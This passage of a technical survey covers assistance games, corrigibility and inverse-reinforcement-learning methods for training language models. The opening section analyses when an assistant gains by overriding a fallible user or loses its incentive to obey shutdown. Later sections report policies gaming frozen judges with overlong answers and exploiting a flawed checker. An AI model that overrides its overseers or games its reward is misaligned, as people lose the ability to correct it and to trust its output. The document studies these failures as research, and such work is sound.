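The advantage of deferring, 1 − p, falls from 0.4 at a belief of 60% to 0.01 at 99%. It can turn negative if the user makes mistakes. Suppose the user gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, stopping good plans and approving bad ones. Deferring is then worth p − ε, so the assistant does better to ignore the user once 1 − p is smaller than ε. If the user errs one time in twenty, this happens when the belief exceeds 95%. *Human Control* (2023) reports this pattern from earlier work, in which the system has an incentive to follow a human who gives optimal instructions but may ignore one who is less rational.

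Overriding a fallible user would be reasonable if p were right, but p comes from the assistant's own prior and human model. Suppose a programming error leads the assistant to put p at 99% for a class of plans of which only half are good. It then overrides the user and averages 0, whereas deferring would have averaged 0.45. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which mistakes in the reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command, even though such mistakes are a main reason for having one. Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than a whole prior and reward function, but he also finds problems with simple ways of building them.

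Widening the prior has limited benefits. If the prior still gives the true goal a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, and the assistant has to explain the user's protests as mistakes. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes, because an assistant that never becomes confident performs badly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, pressed the related argument of "fully updated deference" against Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games. In these games, the machine is meant to accept shutdown because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it would often do better by first learning what people know, and once it has learned all it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance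 Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is unsure only which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask about colours but no reason to ask whether anyone wants the paperclips.

Defenders reply that deference should fade when the machine has learned the right goal. In the calculation above, the loss from not deferring equals the probability that the plan is bad, so a well-calibrated machine stops deferring only when it would gain almost nothing by doing so. They also say that a rational learner can't be expected to treat its thousandth correction like its first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accordingly describe the aim as machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

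This reply seems correct as far as it goes, but it depends on the machine converging on the person's actual goals. Behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their irrationality, so a machine can use all the evidence and still be wrong. Critics wanted correction to work in exactly that case. Assistance games can usefully make correction more likely while the machine is learning, but they can't guard against errors in their own assumptions. As of 2023, *Human Control* had found no algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples.

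In everyday use, uncertainty returns with each new request, because each has a new θ. An assistant that knows a user well still can't be sure which report the user wants today. But it may become confidently wrong about lasting preferences, such as which files must never be deleted.

### Dependence on the human model

Unlike RLHF, which relies on people's ratings, an assistance game needs a model that predicts what the user will do next. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant may do poorly with real users if it misunderstands how people communicate. Lazarski and Fisac use a block-building task to show that getting the model wrong can even take control away from the user.

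A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot initially thinks there is only a 20% chance of that. It also assumes that people act as if they were building alone, so someone who wants A always starts at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's probability for A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B. Neither move leads to A, however rational the robot assumes people to be.

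Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects people to choose informative actions. It takes a block placed at the side to mean goal A and a block placed on top to mean goal B. People who want B can start on top without losing any reward, so the robot can identify the goal after one step. For games with this property, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player, which avoids the hard planning problem entirely. The property is demanding, because every goal must have its own signal and no signal may reduce the person's reward.

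The new robot's success also depends on its model of human behavior. If people actually act as if they were alone and 80% of them want B, half of those who want B start at the side and get the wrong shape. The new robot then succeeds 60% of the time, while the naive robot, which always builds B, succeeds 80% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac reply that, even if its model is inaccurate, such a robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. That is a good argument when the prior is unreliable or the wrong result is harmful. When the prior is accurate and people don't think about the robot, the naive robot gives more of them the shape they want.

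Whether people do teach is therefore an empirical question. In simulations of the cooking game by Malik and colleagues, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the human chose informative actions, even with some noise. When the human acted as if alone, success fell to about 70%, or about 40% with noise. Their pilot study with people found encouraging signs of teaching, but they describe it as very preliminary. A person and a machine also may not settle on the same signals, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players with one agreed policy.

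### Several people with different goals

The cooperative game assumes one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people and tries to maximise some combination of their rewards. Each person wants the best outcome for themselves, so they may have a reason to mislead the machine.

Suppose two people share an office heater, and a machine learns what temperature to set by averaging the settings they demonstrate. One wants 20 degrees and the other wants 24, so honest demonstrations give 22. The second person can get 24 by demonstrating 28. The first can respond by demonstrating 16, which brings the average back to 22, but the machine then infers the wrong preference for each person.

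A better averaging rule can't generally remove the incentive to give misleading demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues adapt Gibbard's theorem from voting theory to the case where people care much more about the machine's later behaviour than about the demonstration itself. If a deterministic rule gives everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, it either lets one person decide the outcome or restricts the machine to two possible outcomes. They also computed one person's best demonstration in a small grid world where the machine runs maximum-entropy IRL on two people's combined data. The best demonstration was honest when the two people wanted similar things and misleading when their wishes were far apart.

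Their partial remedy relies on demonstrations having real effects on the people who give them. Someone who exaggerates by setting the heater to 28 then has to sit in the heat for a while, and the longer the demonstration lasts compared with the machine's later use of it, the less that person gains by exaggerating. People who rate a chatbot's answers are almost unaffected by the ratings they give, so this remedy would do little to keep ratings honest.

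## Experiments that learn rewards from example answers in smaller models

Theory does not settle whether a reward inferred from demonstrations produces a better language model than SFT on the same demonstrations. Researchers have mostly tested this on models with eight billion parameters or fewer. According to Bou and colleagues, the earliest attempts used recurrent networks and small pretrained models.

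*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, describes two earlier methods. TextGAIL (2021) adapted Ho and Ermon's adversarial loop to text and improved on likelihood training. SequenceMatch (2024) used a value-function method called IQLearn and gave the model a token that deletes the previous one, so that it could undo a mistake. Wulfmeier and colleagues then ran the first broad comparison of SFT, IQLearn and adversarial training. The comparison, now dated, used T5 models in three sizes from 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small version of PaLM 2.

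### Likelihood with a penalty

IQLearn uses the network's next-token scores as Q. For each token a of a demonstration, the version that Wulfmeier and colleagues derive minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ · (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))².

The term −log π(a | s) is the ordinary SFT loss. The expression in brackets is the reward that the network's scores imply for the token when β = 1. Squaring it penalises implied rewards far from zero. This is a temporal-difference penalty because it compares the value before the token with the value after it. The weight λ sets the penalty's strength, and at λ = 0 only the SFT loss remains.

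Suppose γ = 1, the value before the token is 5, and the demonstrated token has a probability of 5%, or a log-probability of about −3. If the value after the token is 2, the implied reward and the penalty are both zero. If the value stays at 5, the implied reward is −3, and at λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.9 to an SFT loss of 3.

SFT alone leaves these values undetermined, because adding 10 to every next-token score at one position changes no probability and so doesn't change the SFT loss. The penalty ties the level of the scores at each position to the level at the next, so a late token can influence how the network scores an early one. The penalty also settles the ambiguity about V from the identifiability theorems, but it does so by assuming that token rewards are small, and the demonstrations contain no evidence for that.

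### Small gains in quality, larger ones in diversity

On T5, IQLearn improved quality slightly over SFT on one-sentence news summaries and more clearly on school arithmetic problems. The gain in diversity was larger. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured diversity by how much a model's sampled outputs overlap. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT was a poor substitute because larger bonuses sharply reduced quality.

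PaLM 2 also improved on forum-post summaries, arithmetic and English-to-German translation. On translation, SFT scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. IQLearn made a respectable gain at all seven values of λ, scoring between 33.7 and 35.7.

The advantage tended to be larger when the demonstrations were long or few. With the smallest subsets of the news data, SFT's scores fell as training continued, while IQLearn's did not. Diversity might help a later RLHF stage, where people need different answers to compare, but Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test that.

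All these IQLearn results come from the offline version, which never samples from the model. Adding rollouts to arithmetic training on the smallest T5 barely changed accuracy, though it made outputs considerably more diverse. A toy navigation task may explain this. The online version's success rate was over 11% higher than the offline version's when the agent could return after a wrong move, but the difference was much smaller when it couldn't. This supports the doubt that Swamy and colleagues raised about compounding errors in text, at least for models that give a short answer and can't revise it.

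Offline training also saves a lot of time. For the largest T5, an SFT update took 1,031 milliseconds, an IQLearn update 1,355 and an adversarial update 1,410. Sampling for the online methods took another 1,823. The SFT batches were smaller, so these times somewhat overstate how much slower the other methods are. Even without correcting for this, an adversarial update with sampling took only about three times as long as an SFT update, far less than the 57-fold difference in operations estimated earlier for a reasoning model. The difference is smaller here mainly because these runs sampled one short output per demonstration, while the estimate assumed eight long ones.

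### Trouble with the adversary

Adversarial training was harder to get working. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start it from a T5 model already trained with SFT, because the judge's scores were useful only when the policy's outputs resembled the data. For news summaries, they also kept an SFT term in the loss.

Part of the difficulty comes from text generation, where the policy chooses when to end its answer. It can lose less by stopping immediately if the judge's scores are negative, or gain more reward by continuing if they are positive. Wulfmeier and colleagues made the scores positive, and without the SFT term, T5 often wrote summaries up to the maximum length, which lowered their quality.

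They found adversarial training "highly challenging to stabilize" on PaLM 2 and report PaLM 2 results only for IQLearn. This shows that settings that work on one family of models may not work on the next, a risk that a developer with only one large training run would have to account for. It doesn't show that adversarial training fails beyond some size, because PaLM 2 also differs from T5 in architecture.

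### How good the inferred reward was

Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the reward implied by online IQLearn agreed with the usual quality measures. On forum-post summaries, its rank correlation with word overlap was 0.64. It was 0.43 on translation and 0.17 on arithmetic. Scores from plain SFT had correlations close to zero on all three tasks.

The result for summaries is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of a meaningful reward. Word overlap measures similarity to a human reference summary, and a reward inferred from human summaries could agree with it just because it favours their style. The arithmetic result is more informative because a program checks only the final number. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the low correlation there to the fact that accuracy depends on a few tokens at the end, while the inferred reward adds up contributions from the whole solution. Optimising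 a reward that mostly reflects how solutions look would be dangerous on a task where the goal is a correct answer.

### Rewards from two stages of one model

Later work found a cheaper source of rewards in the fine-tuned model itself. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, save a copy of the model halfway through SFT. They then score each token by

log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s),

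so a token earns reward if the second half of SFT made it more likely. Reinforcement learning starts from the finished SFT model and uses the same 100,000 prompts. In four models with four to eight billion parameters, GPT-4o preferred the result to the SFT model in 57% to 67% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

Subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities is essential because log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them favours short answers. When Li and colleagues used the SFT model's log-probabilities alone, win rates on the same benchmark fell to between 45% and 51%.

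Training on an inferred reward helps even though, according to the theory, the reward holds the same information as an imitating policy. A likely explanation is that the difference between the two checkpoints reflects the direction in which SFT was already moving the model, and reinforcement learning pushes the model further that way. The gains held at several sampling temperatures, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that training only made the model less random.

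Li and colleagues illustrate the token rewards with a worked arithmetic answer in which they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and stayed much the same elsewhere. This would be useful if it held generally, but one example can't establish that, and demonstrations alone don't determine how reward is divided among tokens. The division affected training in at least one case. Mistral's win rate was 47% when the whole reward was given at the end of the answer, compared with 61% when it was spread across tokens.

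Sun and van der Schaar (2024) had already used a similar comparison for whole answers in *Inverse-RLignment*. They used demonstrations from GPT-4 to train GPT-2 on harmlessness and the two-billion-parameter Gemma on helpfulness. A judge that compares GPT-4's answers with those of a much weaker model can succeed by recognising GPT-4's typical verbs or formatting. Sun and van der Schaar therefore trained the judge to distinguish a model's outputs after SFT from its outputs before SFT. Both sets come from closely related models, so quirks of the source should matter less. This judge selected better answers than two others that used the demonstrations directly.

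With this choice, a perfect judge scores an answer y to a prompt x as log π_SFT(y | x) − log π_0(y | x), where π_0 is the model before SFT. The judge therefore can't reward any quality of the demonstrations that the SFT model didn't learn. It can only help find the SFT model's samples that most strongly show what SFT taught.

Sun and van der Schaar left adversarial training to later work and used the fixed judge only to pick the best of several samples, which still worked quite well. On helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the selected answer to the SFT model's in 93% of comparisons and the SFT model's in 3%. Selection by a reward model trained on preferences did about as well, at 94% and 2%. When the two selections were compared directly, the preference-based one won 38% to 32% on helpfulness and lost 23% to 42% on harmlessness, with the rest ties. On these tasks, demonstrations could replace preference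 labels. But GPT-4 had written the demonstrations and also graded the results, so both the selection and the grading could have favored its style.

### Seven rewards for refusing

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, went on to train the policy on a learned reward. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests. Their method, DR-IRL, works as follows:

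1. Collect 1,000 harmful instructions in each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and privacy, and prompt the model to write a few short reasoning steps and a refusal for each.
2. For each category, train a separate reward model that scores these refusals above the policy's own responses.
3. Sample a group of answers to each prompt, score them with the fixed reward model for that category, and reinforce answers that score above the group's average.
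4. Multiply the size of each update by a difficulty weight. The weight depends on how much the model's answer differs in meaning from the demonstration, and on the gap between their rewards.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on models with seven and eight billion parameters. One of their benchmarks, StrongReject, measures how well a model resists attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, with 1 as the best score.

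| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.470 | 0.495 |
| Reinforcement learning with a conventional reward | 0.811 | 0.516 |
| Reinforcement learning with the inferred rewards | 0.892 | 0.596 |
| The same with difficulty weights | 0.936 | 0.880 |

Replacing the conventional reward with inferred rewards added about 0.08 on both models. The difficulty weights added 0.04 on Llama and 0.28 on Qwen. Most of Qwen's improvement over conventional reinforcement learning therefore comes from the weighting, which doesn't depend on IRL. Cheng and colleagues also got gains when they applied the weights to other training methods.

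Even the 0.08 doesn't isolate what IRL adds, because the SFT and conventional runs used a mixture of public preference datasets, while the inferred rewards came from the new refusals. The comparison doesn't include an SFT run on those 7,000 refusals, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the data. Cheng and colleagues also report that their reward models ranked the reference refusal above the model's reply in 91% of pairs. They trained the reward models to make this distinction, so the result is little evidence that the scores are right elsewhere.

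Seven extra reward models raised the total compute only from about 100 GPU-hours to 120, and using a single one for all categories lowered the score on Llama from 0.936 to 0.918. For larger models, it matters more that the model wrote its own example refusals under a careful prompt, so no stronger teacher was necessary. A frontier developer could do the same wherever careful prompting makes a model behave better than it does by default. The method suits refusals because good ones are short and easy to elicit, but a prompt can't elicit a proof that the model is unable to find.

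### Eight readable numbers

Wiliński and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison with SFT because their method, PARED, learns from the same demonstrations. PARED is the adversarial loop with the eight-number judge described earlier. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, which are 4,000 answers to chat prompts, half for adults and half for children. The policy is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, and it is told which audience it is addressing.

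A separate evaluator, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, supplies two of the eight numbers by rating the answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Five more are the shares of the answer that a statistical model assigns to each of five topics, based on its words. The last is the answer's length. The logistic regression uses these eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 inputs. Each audience has its own regression, so a trait can count differently for children and adults.

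After five warm-up steps, PARED refits the regression at every training step. Half the weight goes to the original comparison between demonstrations and the starting model's answers. The other half goes to answers from the last 30 steps and the demonstrations for the same prompts, with newer answers counting for more.

Wiliński and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. They ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and excluded pairs where the two results disagreed.

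| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the evaluator's two ratings | 73.8% | not tested |

With 4,000 demonstrations, adding PARED after SFT raised the number of wins from 522 to 599 out of 800 and reduced losses from 139 to 99. Because the PARED stage did no further training on the demonstration texts, this improvement is good evidence that they contained a usable signal that the SFT run had not learned. But the PARED stage sampled about 80,000 answers, while SFT made a single pass over 4,000 demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show that IRL is the best use of the additional compute.

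With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than SFT alone, though their confidence intervals overlap slightly. Running SFT before PARED added almost nothing. One would expect these results if learning to check answers is easier than learning to produce them, because a regression with 44 inputs needs far fewer examples than a language model.

The evaluator complicates this explanation because its ratings bring in knowledge from a model nine times the size of the policy, and SFT doesn't get that knowledge. To test how much the evaluator contributed, Wiliński and colleagues maximised the average of the two ratings, without a judge. Starting from the original Qwen model, this gave a win rate of 72.4%, practically the same as PARED's 72.1%, so the demonstrations contributed nothing measurable. After SFT, maximising the average made Qwen worse while PARED made it better, so the weights learned from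 demonstrations did matter in that case.

This pattern didn't repeat on a four-billion-parameter Gemma. SFT left the win rate at 50.1%, SFT followed by PARED reached 61.8%, and SFT followed by direct optimisation of the ratings reached 75.9%. On another set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen reached 56.1% with SFT, 66.6% with SFT followed by PARED, and 71.7% with PARED alone. Adding PARED after SFT improved the win rate each time, but the best training method varied with the model and the data.

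It is also unclear why PARED helps after SFT. In theory, the loop brings the policy's answers closer to the demonstrations. When Qwen started without SFT, a measure of that distance based on the eight numbers fell by 69%. After SFT, the same measure roughly tripled during PARED training, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the win rate judged by Gemini went up, so closer imitation of those eight traits didn't cause the improvement.

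### The length shortcut

Because the judge was small, one failure was easy to diagnose. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the judge once, before reinforcement learning, and then froze it. The regression gave length a positive weight for both audiences. When reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen judge scored a random demonstration above a random answer from the policy only about 8% of the time. The policy's win rate was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone.

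Refitting mostly prevented this. Once the policy's answers became too long, length no longer distinguished expert answers from the policy's, so the regression could lower the weight on length. Average length ended near 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8%.

Removing length from the judge's inputs worked nearly as well after SFT, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen judge and 84.6% for a refitted one. Surprisingly, PARED without length also reached 84.6% with no SFT. These figures come from a separate round of grading, so small differences from the earlier figures mean little, but the jump from 72.1% is large. Choosing the judge's inputs well may matter more than refitting it or running SFT first. However, someone has to choose those inputs before training, and length is an unusually easy problem to spot.

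### Stronger teachers and model graders

Judges can be very good at telling demonstrations from other answers but not much use for choosing among answers. Wiliński and colleagues tested judges on answers from GPT-OSS-20B, and the judges ranked a random demonstration above a random model answer about 88% of the time. When the same judges picked the best of 16 answers from the model, Gemini preferred the pick to a random alternative in only 58% of the decided cases. Wiliński and colleagues point out that the 16 answers were often very similar, which limits how much any judge can help.

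Another of their tests suggests that the judges also learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. When the judges ranked GPT-5.1's demonstrations against answers that GPT-5.1 gave under a neutral prompt, their accuracy fell to 68%. So a good part of the difference between the expert and policy answers probably came from the two models' habits, and only part came from the behaviour that the demonstrations were meant to teach.

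The graders may share those habits. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini judged which answers were better in these experiments, and model graders can favour long or polished answers. Wiliński and colleagues used different model families for the teacher, the evaluator and the grader, which avoids the double role that GPT-4 had in the earlier study. They acknowledge that shared stylistic preferences could still explain part of the gain. Blind grading by people would help, especially on professional questions where a fluent wrong answer can fool a general-purpose model. They also trained with a single random seed, so their confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs.

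None of these studies trained a policy of even ten billion parameters, which is a separate gap in the evidence. A model a hundred times larger than the three-billion-parameter Qwen would have 300 billion. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested T5 models across a twelvefold range of sizes. Cheng and colleagues found that DR-IRL also beat their baselines on three-billion-parameter models, but the range from three billion to eight billion is too narrow to forecast results for much larger models.

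Fitting a logistic regression takes as little compute for a huge policy as for a small one, and Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability from refitting it. But the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher or evaluator. The evaluator would have to be about as capable as the policy itself, and if its ratings were reliable, the developer could train on them directly, which worked better on Gemma than training on the reward inferred from demonstrations.

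## Experiments that train a judge alongside a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but most demonstrations, such as a repaired program or a funded grant proposal, show only the expert's finished work. SFT on such data teaches the model to answer without reasoning first.

Ideally, training would make the demonstrated answer likely after whatever reasoning suits the model. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then a sum over every reasoning text z that could come before it:

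π(y | x) = Σ π(z, y | x).

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that there are far too many such texts to add up. They tried two shortcuts on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 19, 11, 48 and 6 can be combined as 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). In the first shortcut, the model wrote its own justification for each expert answer and then trained on both. It solved 12.5% of new puzzles, compared with 40.7% for plain SFT. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded any reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable. The model then solved 2.2%, about the same as before training. On harder mathematics, however, both shortcuts beat SFT by six or seven percentage points with a seven-billion-parameter model.

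Adversarial IRL avoids the sum because the judge can score the answer alone, and reinforcement learning then applies that score to the whole output, including the reasoning. In theory, this is where IRL has its best chance of beating SFT, and on some tasks it does far better. Bou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 20,000 products of four-digit numbers, and it got 0.5% of new products right. When the same model could reason first and was trained with a judge scoring its answers, it got about 95% right.

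### Demonstrations that include the reasoning

Some datasets contain reasoning that a person or a stronger model wrote down. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used three such datasets, covering school arithmetic, medical exam questions and a broad multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a judge that can score each token of the reasoning. The policies had four to eight billion parameters.

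A judge that only has to tell the expert's reasoning from the policy's can succeed by recognising the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore counted the policy's own reasoning as a good example whenever its final answer agreed with the expert's. They also put errors into expert reasoning and used the results as bad examples. Counting the policy's agreeing answers as good raised the share of arithmetic problems that a three-billion-parameter model solved from 31% to 56%.

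When a problem has one right answer, comparing the model's answer with the expert's does the job of a verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as working without an external one. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks where two good answers can look different. Even with this help, R-AIRL scored one to five points lower than reinforcement learning with a verifier in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It beat SFT in seven of the nine, counting the best of three versions each time.

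The three versions differ in how often the judge gives a score, and more frequent scores made training less reliable. With one score at the end of the reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% on arithmetic. With a score for every token, it reached 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for SFT. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy.

Frequent scores were useful for finding errors, though. Fanconi and colleagues changed a number or an arithmetic sign in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. With a score every 15 tokens, that fall came within seven tokens of the planted error in 66% to 86% of cases, 13 to 30 percentage points above chance. Demonstrations alone can't determine how reward divides among tokens, so this information must have come from elsewhere, probably from the corrupted expert reasoning, which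 contained the same kinds of error as the test.

*rePIRL* also learns token rewards from expert reasoning but stays closer to the maximum-entropy formula. The formula compares demonstrations with responses from the best policy for the current reward, but training has only rollouts from the current policy, which is not yet the best one. To correct for this, the method weights each rollout τ by exp(r(τ))/π(τ), where r(τ) is its learned reward and π(τ) is its probability under the policy. This gives more weight to rollouts that the policy produces too rarely for their reward. On models with three and four billion parameters, rePIRL outperformed other ways of learning step-by-step rewards across seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. However, it also uses a separate reward for the final outcome, so it does not learn from demonstrations alone.

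### Demonstrations that contain only answers

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, needs no expert reasoning. One model plays both policy and judge. As the judge, it reads a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and reasons about them before picking one as the expert's or declaring a tie. The policy earns 1 point if the judge mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. If the judge saw only one answer at a time, it would have to guess once the policy matched the expert, and its guesses would make a poor reward.

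On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 54.4% of puzzles with RARO and 57.7% with RLVR. The improvement came from search, in which the model proposed combinations, checked them and backtracked. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7%. On DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 harder mathematics problems, the accuracies were as follows.

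| Policy | SFT | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO's lead over SFT grew from about 6 points to 15. Here too, though, the reference answer probably provides much of the signal that a verifier would. The expert's answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number or a formula, so a judge given it alongside the model's answer can rely largely on whether the two agree.

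Poetry is a harder test because a good poem doesn't have to resemble the one in the dataset. Cai and colleagues trained on roughly 40,000 published poems and asked GPT-5 to compare the model's poems with the originals. GPT-5 preferred the seven-billion-parameter model's poem 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after SFT. The gain is large, but GPT-5 also wrote the prompts, and no people graded the poems.

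*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called GAD to ordinary chat. GAD trains students with 3 to 14 billion parameters on demonstrations from a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The judge starts as a copy of the student and learns to score the teacher's reply above the student's. GPT-4o graded the 14-billion-parameter student's replies at 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, and the teacher's at 51.7. Human annotators also preferred GAD's replies to SFT's in most comparisons.

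The GAD student outscored its own teacher on this test, which raises some suspicion about the grading. Its replies averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher and 319 for SFT, and model graders can favour longer replies. Ye and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score among those whose replies were not too long, which inflates the result somewhat. The human preferences are therefore better evidence. They support a real gain over SFT, but not the claim that the student caught up with GPT-5-Chat.

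A judge can assess qualities that a verifier misses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the verifier's score by the judge's in a method called VARL. A wrong answer scores zero, and a right one scores higher if it looks like a person's work. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs, VARL raised its accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as those of human programmers. RLVR also raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to.

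VARL also improved story writing, where another language model's preference replaced the verifier. An eight-billion-parameter model's win rate against human-written stories rose from 2% to 22%. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while a model trained with RLVR learned to exploit the flaw.

Damani and colleagues also trained the model using the judge's score without the verifier. It learned to make small edits, but its bug-fixing accuracy did not improve. A small edit is easy to recognise, but checking whether a program works requires running it or tracing through its steps. This is evidence against relying on a judge alone, at least one of that size.

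| Method | What it learns from | What the judge reads | Parameters in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning and answers | Reasoning and answer, token by token | 4–8 billion |
| rePIRL | Expert reasoning and answers, plus an outcome reward | Reasoning and answer, token by token | 3–4 billion |
| RARO | Expert answers | The expert's and the policy's answers together | 1.5–7 billion |
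| GAD | A stronger model's replies | One reply | 3–14 billion |
| VARL | Human answers and a verifier | One answer, or a summary of it | 7–8 billion |
| RAL | Reference answers | One answer | 0.6–32 billion |

### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

The last method in the table, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), is Bou and colleagues' attempt to get by on the judge alone. They published it in October 2026. The policy and the judge are separate models from the Qwen3 family, so a developer can enlarge one without the other. Each training step is a version of the adversarial loop:

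1. The policy produces several outputs for each prompt, each with its own reasoning and answer. An output in the wrong format earns nothing and stays out of the judge's training data, so that no reasoning leaks into it.
2. The judge reads the prompt and one answer, never the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The reward is the probability it gives to A.
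3. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that scored above the average for their prompt.
4. The judge trains on these answers and the matching reference answers, unless it is already too far ahead. An update gate follows its recent accuracy and skips its training while that stays above a threshold, usually 75%. After 50 skipped updates in a row, the judge trains anyway.

For their final experiment, Bou and colleagues added two more safeguards. A replay buffer stores the policy's answers from the last 500 steps and supplies a third of the judge's training examples, so that the judge can still detect the policy's earlier tricks. The slower copy of the judge, which computes the rewards, moves only 0.5% of the way towards the newest version after each update.

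A one-token judge has no room to work through a long multiplication, but it could still learn some signs of correctness, for example, that 4,321 × 5,678 must end in 8 and lie near 25 million. Once the policy stops making errors that are this easy to spot, the judge has to find subtler ones. Bou and colleagues call this a curriculum. Consistent with this idea, their judges gave higher scores to answers closer to the true product, and the relationship was stronger with larger judges.

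Another possible explanation is that the judge memorised some of the reference products, since training went through the 20,000 multiplication problems about 19 times. It would then work as an answer key for the training problems. The policy could still learn to multiply from that, but the judge would not have inferred any rule, and memorised answers help less where many different answers are good. In a second task, Countdown-Code, the policy has to write the solution to a number puzzle into a small program. The judge's prompt for this task defines a valid solution, so the judge had to learn to apply the rule but did not have to infer the goal from examples.

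### Frozen and co-trained judges

Training the judge throughout takes extra work, and a developer might prefer to train it once and leave it alone. A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the judge looks at only one feature of an answer, which a share ρ of the expert's answers and a share π of the policy's answers have. An ideal judge gives an answer with that feature the score

D = ρ/(ρ + π).

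Suppose 80% of real medical abstracts are about patients and 20% are about laboratory animals, while the policy writes half of each. A patient abstract scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 and an animal abstract scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29, so the policy shifts towards patients. If the judge is frozen, nothing stops that shift, because patient abstracts keep scoring 0.62 even when the policy writes nothing else.

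If the judge keeps training and the policy comes to write only patient abstracts, their score falls to 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, while an animal abstract would score nearly 1. The policy does best by matching the 80/20 split, which earns 0.5. Damani and colleagues prove this in general for an ideal judge. The result explains how co-training can preserve variety as well as quality.

Ye and colleagues directly compared a frozen judge with one that kept training. In the frozen run, they first trained the judge on a fixed student's replies. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit the frozen judge with replies of up to 1,300 tokens. When the judge kept training, this failure did not appear over thousands of steps. The frozen judge in PARED was quite different, but it also failed by rewarding length in much the same way.

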